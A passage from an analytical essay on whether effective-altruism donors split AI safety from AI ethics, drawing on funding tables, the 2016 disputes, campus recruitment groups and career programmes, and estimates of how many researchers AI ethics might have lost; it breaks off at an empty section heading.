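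Donors had some influence on the paper. Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, and the acknowledgements thank Karnofsky and two of his colleagues for comments or discussions. But the two lead authors worked at Google, and the paper places MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a separate "futurist community" whose work it calls more philosophical. So in 2016 a machine-learning researcher could work on AI safety while keeping some distance from the people EA donors knew best.

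### The quarrel of 2016

Between May and July 2016 the White House held four public workshops on the future of AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all of them, and recalls in the podcast *Transcript* (2016) how often researchers stood up to insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise the workshops, made nearly the opposite complaint in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016). They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems that hospitals, courts and employers already used.

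Crawford and Calo objected to how researchers studied AI as well as to the topics they chose. They wanted researchers to study a system together with the institution around it. One of their examples was a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending asthma patients home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. A safety researcher could have found this fault as easily as an ethics researcher. Crawford and Calo also pointed out that existing methods of ethical design tend to assume that the system will be built, and are less help in deciding whether to build it. They asked governments, foundations and companies to fund much more research of the kind they proposed.

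Crawford had already raised the issue of money in June, in her New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about the singularity by Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. In the closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, she observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". The essay made much of the charge that Gebru later would, but didn't mention effective altruism. CHAI had not yet received its grant, and Crawford was probably referring mostly to Musk's money.

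### Whether the split came first

These dates seriously weaken the strong version of the charge, that there would be no separate AI safety field without EA money. By the spring of 2016, people who feared AI catastrophe had their own institutes, donors, open letter and best-selling book, even though GiveWell had been declining to recommend their oldest organisation. The disputes in print did follow Open Philanthropy's announcement, by a few weeks in Crawford's case, but a statement of plans can hardly have caused a quarrel about Musk and Bostrom. A defender of the strong version could reasonably reply that a few small institutes are not a field, but that turns the claim into one about size, which is much closer to the weak version.

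Organised AI safety depended on private wealth from its first year, when the Atkinses paid for the Singularity Institute, and Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all gave before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. This chronology is therefore consistent with the view that technology fortunes created the field. Gebru's list of backers includes all three men, so she would need to change only the label "effective altruism", though that label is the part of her charge that identifies a movement and its methods.

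The communities' early differences don't mean they were bound to stay apart. Both were tiny in 2016. The ethics community had held its first machine-learning workshop less than two years before, and the safety community's oldest institute had just celebrated raising $631,957. Their members attended the same machine-learning conference and argued at the same White House workshops. AI safety was not yet a single community either, since "Concrete Problems" kept its distance from MIRI. Without large grants, machine-learning safety researchers might have drifted towards the fairness researchers, whose methods were closer to theirs than MIRI's were. Open Philanthropy later became MIRI's largest donor as well as CHAI's founding donor, and may have helped to hold the safety groups together. No one can check this directly, but money could have turned an early difference into a lasting division in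 this way.

The division between the two communities persisted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which calls itself a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list, mentions privacy, fairness and ethics in one sentence and then leaves them out "for purposes of scope". By then EA donors had been funding the field for five years. Companies had also put far more AI into use, and Bo and colleagues connect the growth of both fields since the mid-2010s to that adoption. To separate the effects of funding and adoption, researchers would need to know how often members of the two communities wrote papers together before and after 2016. Roytburg and Miller's collaboration data begin in 2020, too late for the comparison.

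The weak version therefore still stands, and Open Philanthropy's plans give it some support. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that most groups working on these risks already had ties to effective altruism and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. He wanted leading machine-learning researchers to take over the thinking about these risks, and he proposed fellowships and other "pipeline building" to train more people. He tentatively gave job losses and inequality lower priority because he expected them to come gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. He also worried that his own circle was an echo chamber. If the plan worked, it would bring AI safety researchers closer to mainstream machine learning, but it gave them no particular reason to move closer to AI ethics.

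## How much money each community received, and from whom

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that people around the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, the year after Karnofsky announced his plans. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online post that adds up the main donors' grants, starts from that estimate. The figure can't include all of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI that year. On the ethics side, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and two smaller donors announced $27 million in January 2017 for an Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, based at Harvard and MIT. So neither community had an obvious lead in grants while the ethics researchers were still building their own conference.

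AI safety now receives far more money than AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations with concerns closer to those of AI ethics, promised $500 million in October 2025, but spread over five years.

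### What the safety donors gave

Donors and journalists variously count grants already awarded, commitments that may take several years to pay out, and forecasts that may not come true. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* counts Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2023. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people looking for grants, lists each donor's giving in 2025 and likely giving in 2026, but says that many of its numbers are best guesses. Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

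| Period | Donor | Amount | Kind of figure | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $330 million | grants | Campos and Schiff |
| February–August 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $32 million | grants, some perhaps unpaid | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2023 alone | Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | grants | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
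| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | grants | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | estimate | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | forecast | Coefficient Giving |
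| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | plan | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

The rise from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is partly due to a difference in what was counted. The first figure covers only grants that the post's author classed as AI safety, while the second includes security and field-building. The post, updated in January 2025, also gives Open Philanthropy's total since 2017 as about $336 million. That is only $6 million more than Campos and Schiff's total for the years up to 2023, although Open Philanthropy says it committed $168 million in 2024. Either the post omits a lot of funding or its author didn't update that total.

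Counts for the last two years differ even more. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, two and a half times as much. Transformer may have counted only published grants under one heading. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted published grants under two headings and got $400 million for 2025 alone, which is more than Coefficient Giving itself claims for that year. The Bulletin's author did not know how much Coefficient Giving had given in unpublished grants. The sums are large by any of these counts, but a critic who compares one donor's commitments with another's published grants could be wrong by a factor of two.

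A single donor dominates by any count. The bulletin's estimates for 2025 total roughly $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other rich donors, came next with $60 million. Campos and Schiff write that "it is difficult to overstate the importance" of Open Philanthropy's money, because the organisation could use it to express its strategic preferences through so many channels at once.

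The money is also concentrated among a few recipients. In the online post's data, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant is $257,000 but the average is $1.67 million, because a few very large grants account for much of the total. Its largest so far, approved in 2026, gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many people at the start of their careers, made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, these came to just under $35 million across all its causes, or about $43,000 each. Those small grants might do more to change who enters a field than the one grant to Resolution, which is a reason not to judge influence by dollar totals alone.

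The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August, according to the online post's estimate. It gave $5 million to Ought, the nonprofit that built the research assistant Elicit, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory at Cornell. After FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, recipients had to return many of the grants received in the previous three months. In 2023, Tallinn's fund gave about $30 million, more than half of the post's total for that fund since 2019. Whether or not Tallinn meant to fill the gap, the field as a whole lost much less money than the collapse suggests, which makes the collapse less useful as a natural experiment.

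### The half a billion dollars

Two critical accounts from 2023 give nearly the same sum for different things. The Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy alone had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt put funding for the whole ecosystem of groups worried about human extinction from AI at half a billion dollars.

The Post counted think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research funding and scholarships as part of the talent pipeline, so even a grant that pays an established scientist's salary would qualify. Readers who took "pipeline" to mean student recruitment would therefore greatly overestimate what the donor spent on students. The campus grant that the article describes in most detail, more than $1.5 million for an initiative on existential risk at Stanford, is about 0.3% of the article's total. The article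 does not break down that total, which is well above the $330 million that Campos and Schiff count for Open Philanthropy's entire AI programme by 2023. The difference may come from grants that the donor filed under other causes, such as its general support for the EA community.

The online post's figures for the whole ecosystem add up to close to half a billion dollars. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund, the FTX Future Fund and the AI part of the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $430 million, with a small overlap because Open Philanthropy also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute and several cryptocurrency gifts to that institute and MIRI bring the sum to about $485 million. But the post's chart leaves out a gift of $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift, which no EA grantmaker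 decided on, raises the total to about $1.15 billion and makes up more than half of it. Whether "EA money" was half a billion dollars or twice that depends mostly on whether one counts this gift as EA money.

The totals for AI safety also include a grant that some safety advocates regard as harmful. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI. According to Campos and Schiff, some in the safety community say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some say over its approach. If OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, the grant made little difference to its size, and a total that includes it overstates how much the donors enlarged the field.

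### What the ethics side received

AI ethics has no single donor comparable to Open Philanthropy in AI safety. The field's money comes from older foundations, government research agencies, universities and the companies whose products its researchers criticise. Four joint programmes indicate the scale of this funding.

| Announced | Programme | Sum promised | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | foundations and technology investors |
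| 2019 | Fairness in AI | up to $20 million over three years | US National Science Foundation and Amazon, half each |
| 2023 | Joint pledge by ten foundations | over $200 million | Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and others |
| 2025 | Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | MacArthur, Omidyar Network and eight others |

These are all sums that donors promised, and researchers may have received different amounts. A foundation can count money it had already planned to spend towards a joint pledge, and several foundations joined both the 2023 and 2025 pledges. Both pledges also cover more than AI ethics research. The 2023 pledge covers uses of AI in the public interest as well as protection from its harms, and Humanity AI includes education and culture. The fairness programme is the easiest of the four to follow from promise to payment because the National Science Foundation publishes its awards.

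Before the pledge of November 2023, the two ethics programmes in the table came to $47 million, about a ninth of the roughly $430 million from the EA-linked donors. Humanity AI's promise averages $100 million a year, and Coefficient Giving will give about ten times that in 2026 if it meets its forecast.

Both ratios leave out much of the support for AI ethics. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a field with branches in philosophy, sociology, law-related policy work, communications and history. A university supports AI ethics without making a grant when a philosopher it employs to teach also writes about algorithmic discrimination. The same difficulty affects the online post's estimates of what universities contribute to AI safety, which range from $220,000 to $64 million a year depending on how much related work is counted. Its author settled on about $1 million, plus a temporary government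 programme. The range for AI ethics would probably be wider and its upper end higher, since more of its researchers hold ordinary university posts.

Single organisations are easier to compare than fields. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. The comparison is imperfect because the grants came nearly four years apart and Redwood needs expensive computing power. Even so, an independent safety organisation can now plan for a budget of a size that independent ethics organisations have rarely had.

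More money has not always brought more attention from governments. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics was unusually successful for a new policy subject, and that official AI strategies very commonly contain long sections on it. The ethics community achieved this mostly before the large pledges. If funding determined a field's influence, AI safety should have been ahead in these documents from about 2019, when EA donors were already spending about $40 million a year on it.

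The size test therefore supports the weak version of the charge more than the strong one. The two communities' funding was of the same order of magnitude in 2017, when their leading members were already arguing in print, and the largest gap came in the 2020s. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) describes Moskovitz and other donors as paying for an "insular universe" in which to study AI safety. But it also says the field has been divorced "since its inception" from older civil-society work on bias and privacy, and the field began well before Moskovitz funded it.

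### Companies as employers and patrons

Companies could have divided the researchers without philanthropists. The online post estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Its author guessed the size of each team, multiplied it by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The central estimate is about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. By then a safety researcher could have made a career in industry without an EA grant, though EA ideas may well have influenced who applied for those jobs.

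Companies that worried about both kinds of harm usually assigned them to separate teams. A responsible-AI team typically reviews products before release, such as by checking whether a face-recognition tool fails more often on dark skin. A safety team in the same company tends to work with the people who train the next model. The two teams have different managers and deadlines, and their members can spend years in one company without writing a paper together. This would make collaboration rare even if every researcher had the same values. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data could help test this explanation if someone sorted the papers by employer and checked whether the separation is as sharp inside companies as outside them.

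Companies also closed ethics teams for reasons of their own. Google's break with Gebru in 2020 was over a paper. In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Musk dismissed about half of its staff, including most of its machine-learning ethics team. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible-AI team that November. Musk's cuts are harder to separate from AI safety funding because he had been one of the first large donors to AI safety. But he cut nearly every part of Twitter, and his gift to the Future of Life Institute had not come through an EA grantmaker.

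OpenAI also dissolved a safety team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team, called Superalignment, worked on controlling systems smarter than people. But researchers who left company safety teams probably had an easier time staying in research, because by 2024 they could apply to a range of well-funded nonprofits. The ethics researchers whom Twitter and Microsoft dismissed had fewer such places to go. If so, philanthropy affected who stayed in research after companies cut their teams.

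Much of academic AI ethics depends on company money too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compare the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that, at four North American universities, more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argue that this money helps companies look responsible and influences which questions academics ask.

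Selection weakens this evidence too, since a company can choose to fund academics who already find its products acceptable. Much of the money also supports work that has nothing to do with ethics. Amazon paid for half of the fairness programme but had no part in choosing the winners, so its money could more easily affect how much fairness research was done than what the research concluded. Gebru co-wrote her critical paper while employed by Google, which suggests that people paid by a company can criticise it up to a point that the company decides. In any case, both the safety community and the ethics community have outside funders.

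The influence of companies can be hard to separate from that of donors, as the recent popularity of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability research, shows. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers associated with the company. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, explained why academics in their own field joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These academics changed their topic when the money and students arrived, but they came from research on language processing, and there is no evidence in the account that they would otherwise have worked on discrimination.

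The two sources of money are also becoming more closely linked. Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Anthropic's staff could soon become major donors as well. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main vehicles for them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if Anthropic's staff become major donors to it, "EA money" and "company money" will no longer be separate explanations for what safety researchers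 do.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Smith asked Berger whether organisations such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said they clearly would not. Berger has an interest in that answer, but it is plausible for the nonprofits. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, which leaves donors as the main alternative to a company job. Berger's answer doesn't apply to the company teams, which make products and can pay for themselves. Without EA money, AI safety would probably have been smaller and more corporate, with far fewer independent organisations.

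If Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, AI ethics would not necessarily have received more money. The couple's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so the money would most likely have gone to preventing malaria or improving the welfare of chickens, or stayed in their own investments. AI safety took about 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving between 2017 and the date of the online post's count. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organisation's total for 2025 at over $1 billion, which makes AI safety's share that year about a third. The organisation's forecasts for 2026 would bring the share to about half.

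Some of effective altruism's harshest critics also say the global poor lost out. Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, charges that the movement used global poverty as bait. She cites its own 2017 survey, which found that newcomers typically start with poverty relief and move on to other causes. Her account of who lost out doesn't include AI ethics. Even a loss to the poor is hard to see in the recent totals, because Coefficient Giving says it is also increasing its giving to global health and animal welfare this year.

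Open Philanthropy's spokesperson Mike Levine told the Post that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that the theoretical risks were getting too little attention from others, partly because they seemed speculative. This reason was weaker in 2016 than it later became, because fairness research was then a small field too, and Crawford and Calo were asking foundations to pay for much more of it. Open Philanthropy also says in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it sometimes funds areas that already have many funders, if they are big enough to offer good opportunities. So its decision to leave fairness to others must also rest on a judgement that catastrophe matters more.

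Donors to AI ethics do not seem to have withdrawn when EA money arrived. Their two largest joint pledges came in 2023 and 2025, after AI safety had become prominent. The release of ChatGPT is the most likely reason for these pledges, but some foundations may also have given more because they thought one view of AI's dangers was getting too much support. In that case, EA money would have indirectly increased funding for AI ethics.

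EA donors could have reduced funding for AI ethics where both communities draw on the same budget. The National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If the agency started the programme because of that contribution, up to $15 million of public research money went to safety as a result, and some of it might otherwise have paid for work on fairness. The sum is small compared with the agency's computer science budget of about $1 billion a year, and the agency might have started the programme anyway.

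Competition for staff could matter more than competition for grants. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money so that they can pay higher salaries and "compete for top talent". A small ethics institute that depends on foundation grants can't easily match those salaries. It could therefore lose a researcher to AI safety even if no donor had cut its funding.

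## Recruiting students and steering careers

Students usually choose a subject years before an AI safety or AI ethics institute could hire them. The critics' complaint about drawing students away concerns this earlier choice. Together, their accounts describe a sequence in which a grant pays for a campus group, the group runs a reading course, career advisers point its members towards AI safety jobs, and some members take them.

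Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, went through much of that sequence at Harvard. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, tells his story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. When he arrived, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks. He later attended a long workshop in California and an interpretability bootcamp, directed the safety group that Harvard students had formed by then, and eventually joined OpenAI. Wu gives much of the credit to fellow students who "made sure to bump me to apply to things". His story suggests that encouragement from friends can matter as much as the arguments in the book, but Bergal admits that she partly cherry-picked her examples, so it doesn't show how many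 students follow this path.

### The Washington Post's investigation

The best-known account of the campus groups is a Washington Post investigation from July 2023, which centres on Stanford. In 2018, Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop a freshman class there on preventing human extinction, which he taught with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but he soon found that some were more concerned that AI could become as smart as people and destroy humanity.

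Open Philanthropy gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research, hosts a yearly conference and sponsors a student group. But Stanford AI Alignment, the campus safety group the Post describes, began only in the summer of 2022. Some students seem to have worried about AI safety before that group existed, though they may have picked up the concern from Stanford's effective altruism club.

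Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start the group, did change his plans. He had cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming, and he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Then he joined the effective altruism club, and AI's rapid progress in 2022 made the warnings seem more credible to him. His post announcing the group included a drawing of a tree in which the soil represented a broad range of students. He planned to "funnel" the most promising of them up through the trunk. Metcalf later used the word "funnel" as a criticism.

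In the same post Mukobi wrote that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". He worried about the reputational risk of working in a field that some people considered sketchy. This is the strongest evidence in the article for the weak version of the charge, because a group that avoids sceptical professors also keeps its members away from the people most likely to show them another way of studying harm from AI. However, Mukobi himself came from animal welfare, so his own change of plans did not take anyone away from AI ethics.

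The group's seminar counted for course credit. Mukobi advertised it to student mailing lists without mentioning effective altruism and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. The Post counted safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many of them led by students on a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. An undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance, and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

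*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) summarised the investigation for the Effective Altruism Forum, and Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied there the next day. He accepted the Post's figure of nearly half a billion dollars as a fair total for eight years, if it included some general spending on effective altruism and existential risk. But he said that less than 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses, which comes to at most about $25 million. The $80,000 was for a student who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city, and most organisers got much less. He gave one American group's budget of about $7,500 as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

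Gertler's numbers show that donors weren't paying large salaries to undergraduates across the country, but they don't show that the groups had little influence. Bergal argues that workshops and events can have a sizeable effect on careers without being exceptionally good, and that donors and organisers still neglect university groups, given what those groups have achieved. If she is right, $7,500 for books and a retreat could change several careers. Open Philanthropy can't easily defend the grants by pointing to their small size when its own staff recommend such grants for their large effects.

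He also denied that AI safety distracts people from present harms, noting that few people think concern about catastrophic sea-level rise distracts from the bad weather that climate change already causes. He added that the difficulty of getting systems to behave as their designers intend contributes to algorithmic bias and could also lead to more extreme harms, so the two communities are "pulling in the same direction". That is reasonable as a point about research, at least for systems that fail to do what their designers wanted. But it doesn't address the competition for people, because a student who spends a career on one kind of harm can't also spend it on the other.

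### The groups since 2023

Open Philanthropy has since handed over the funding of campus organisers to Kairos, a small nonprofit. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced the change in July 2025 in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The fellowship replaced the programme the Post had described, and its terms look more modest. A group gets $500 to start and can then apply for more against a budget, while some graduate students may receive a stipend for their time (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025).

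The network has grown quickly under these terms. Kairos reported that the number of groups had risen from a few dozen to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in grants, or roughly $14,000 per group. The fellowship later grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Kairos had only three employees in January 2026, but it has since announced that it raised $50 million for its work, which also includes a research mentoring programme. It could name about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, though some of them would probably have found such jobs anyway.

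Funding for recruitment in general has grown too. The Coefficient Giving team that Bergal works for gave away over $150 million in 2025, at least six times what Open Philanthropy had spent on student activities in the eight years to 2023. The comparison is loose because the team also funds fellowships, conferences, career advice and journalism. Bergal also reports that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common for them to encounter AI safety directly. A campus group today may therefore be recruiting students who were already curious about AI because of ChatGPT and would have looked for a way to work on its risks anyway.

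### What careers advisers change

80,000 Hours gives career advice through articles, a job board and individual calls. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had come across effective altruism online at 14, but at Cambridge he expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". His call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he had been too much of a perfectionist about safety careers and should just gather information. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships instead.

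Nanda is a fairly clear case of someone whose advisers and friends helped to redirect his career, though he was leaving Jane Street rather than AI ethics. Bergal's other examples include Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a mentoring fellowship for new safety researchers. Kidd's interest in catastrophes moved from climate activism to models of nuclear winter and then, after he read *The Precipice*, to AI. He is closer to the people critics have in mind, since he already wanted to work on a public problem, but he wasn't leaving AI ethics either.

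80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says recruitment can backfire by moving people into less valuable work than they would otherwise have done. The organisation thinks this is rare, and says advice usually just prompts people to think more carefully about their options. But it judges value by its own ranking of problems, which puts catastrophic AI risk near the top. An adviser who sent a future fairness researcher into alignment would count that as a success, so the organisation's assessment would miss the loss critics complain of.

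### What recruits would otherwise have done

The word "diverted" fits only students who would have entered AI ethics if donors had not paid for recruitment. In most of the surveys, people who already work on these risks report what influenced them, not whether they would otherwise have gone into AI ethics.

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy ran its first survey of what had led people towards longtermist work. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports up to 217 responses to each question. Staff and their advisers chose whom to invite, mostly because they expected those people's careers to do a great deal of good. Not all of the respondents worked on AI. University groups received 65–75% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. But EA groups and discussion platforms together received only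 10–20% of the credit across everything staff asked about, while organisations such as 80,000 Hours received 60–70%. Rose acknowledges that the data are mostly about success stories and contain very little about people who left this path, or who could have started on it but didn't.

In the 2023 survey, 329 respondents named their top four influences without a list to choose from. Of these, 82 people (25%) named a university group, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 37 (11%) named Yudkowsky's writing. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was trying to evaluate. Respondents also knew that a funder was asking, which may have made them think of programmes it paid for. So the survey probably overstates the programmes' importance, by an unknown amount.

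MATS did ask people what they would otherwise have done, at the start of its programme in the winter of 2023–24. The 63 participants completed the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". The most common answers were:

| What participants would have done that winter | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Work at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
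| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Classes | 13% |

If each person gave one answer, as instructed, 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. But according to MATS's summary, people could give several answers, so the two groups may overlap. None of the four answers is AI ethics, and none of the comments MATS quotes mentions it. The published answers leave out up to 29% of the participants, however, and a few of them could have named AI ethics.

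The bigger weakness is that MATS asked too late. It had told applicants that its ideal candidate wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and knew the field about as well as someone who had finished a course on alignment. Anyone who fits that description had already chosen between safety and ethics, perhaps as a first-year student at a club's introductory evening. Rose found that people had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, when many students have no speciality to be diverted from. The question also covered only one winter, so a participant who answered "classes" might have gone on to either community.

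BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, has figures from slightly earlier in the process. Of 342 people who took its course in 2022, 123 were later working roughly full time on AI safety, including 18 who had been doing so before the course. Of the other 105, only 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. The rest hoped to work in the field, so for most of them the course probably brought forward or improved a move they already had in mind. The course may have diverted some of the 20 from other work, but the figures don't show what they would have done without it.

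*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Each programme rejects most of its applicants and has their numerical scores and contact details, so it could find out what those who narrowly missed a place are doing now. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, and does not aim to be the deciding factor for all of them. That is a fair account of its purpose, but it makes MATS a poor example of diverting people into AI safety, because the people Kidd describes were going there anyway.

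Thomas-Walters points out that a recruit doesn't enlarge the AI safety field if the organisation would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate. Critics and donors both tend to overlook this. The candidate who misses out has to find other work, possibly in AI ethics, so counting the recruits who gave up ethics for safety would overstate the net loss to ethics.

Following up the near-misses would be the quickest way to learn whether any of them turn to fairness or accountability research, but it would miss students who chose earlier. Comparing universities could help account for those students. Rose found that the credit was spread very unevenly even among the highest-ranked universities, with room for much more impact at places such as Princeton and MIT. If safety groups draw students away from AI ethics, applications for ethics courses and doctorates should have grown more slowly at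 Stanford than at Princeton after Stanford's group expanded. Stanford also differs from Princeton in other ways, such as being closer to the AI companies, so the comparison would need to include several universities and the years before each group began.

### How many people AI ethics could have lost

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people were working full time to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who estimates about 1,100 people, with roughly 600 doing technical work and 500 working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Three years earlier the total was about 400.

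The estimate adds up the staff of organisations, so it misses academics who study safety at institutions that don't use the label. It also includes some people whom few would call safety researchers. It counts 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford co-founded, and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data. It counts another 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, much of whose work is on ethics and the humanities. Together they are 55 of the 1,100, or 5%.

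80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time jobs in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with this total. Unless almost everyone in the field took the course, BlueDot must be using a wider definition of such jobs, or the field must have grown a lot since the 2025 estimate. The number of people AI ethics might have lost is therefore uncertain, as is where they would otherwise have gone.

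With 1,100 as a working figure, the possible loss depends on what share of safety workers would not be in the field without EA money, and what share of those people would have joined AI ethics. Nobody has measured either share, so all the percentages below are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Would otherwise have joined AI ethics | Loss if the money recruited all 1,100 | Loss if it recruited half |
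|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | about 28 |
| 20% | 220 | 110 |
| 50% | 550 | 275 |

The middle column is an upper limit for each row, since some people worked on AI safety before EA donors got involved and others would have entered the field later without them. Even so, 55 people would staff nearly four organisations of AI Now's estimated size, and 550 would staff more than 36.

The bottom row is hard to believe for technical researchers. MATS's participants mostly expected to do alignment research, write software or study, and Nanda had an offer from a trading firm. The share could be higher in policy work, where a law or politics graduate who wants to regulate AI might be qualified for jobs at both a safety think tank and the Ada Lovelace Institute. If 5% of the 600 technical workers and 20% of the 500 others would otherwise have gone into AI ethics, the loss would be 130 people. That estimate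 still assumes that the money recruited everyone, and it counts all recruits equally, though losing one person who would have founded an ethics institute could matter more than losing ten junior researchers.

### Growth on both sides

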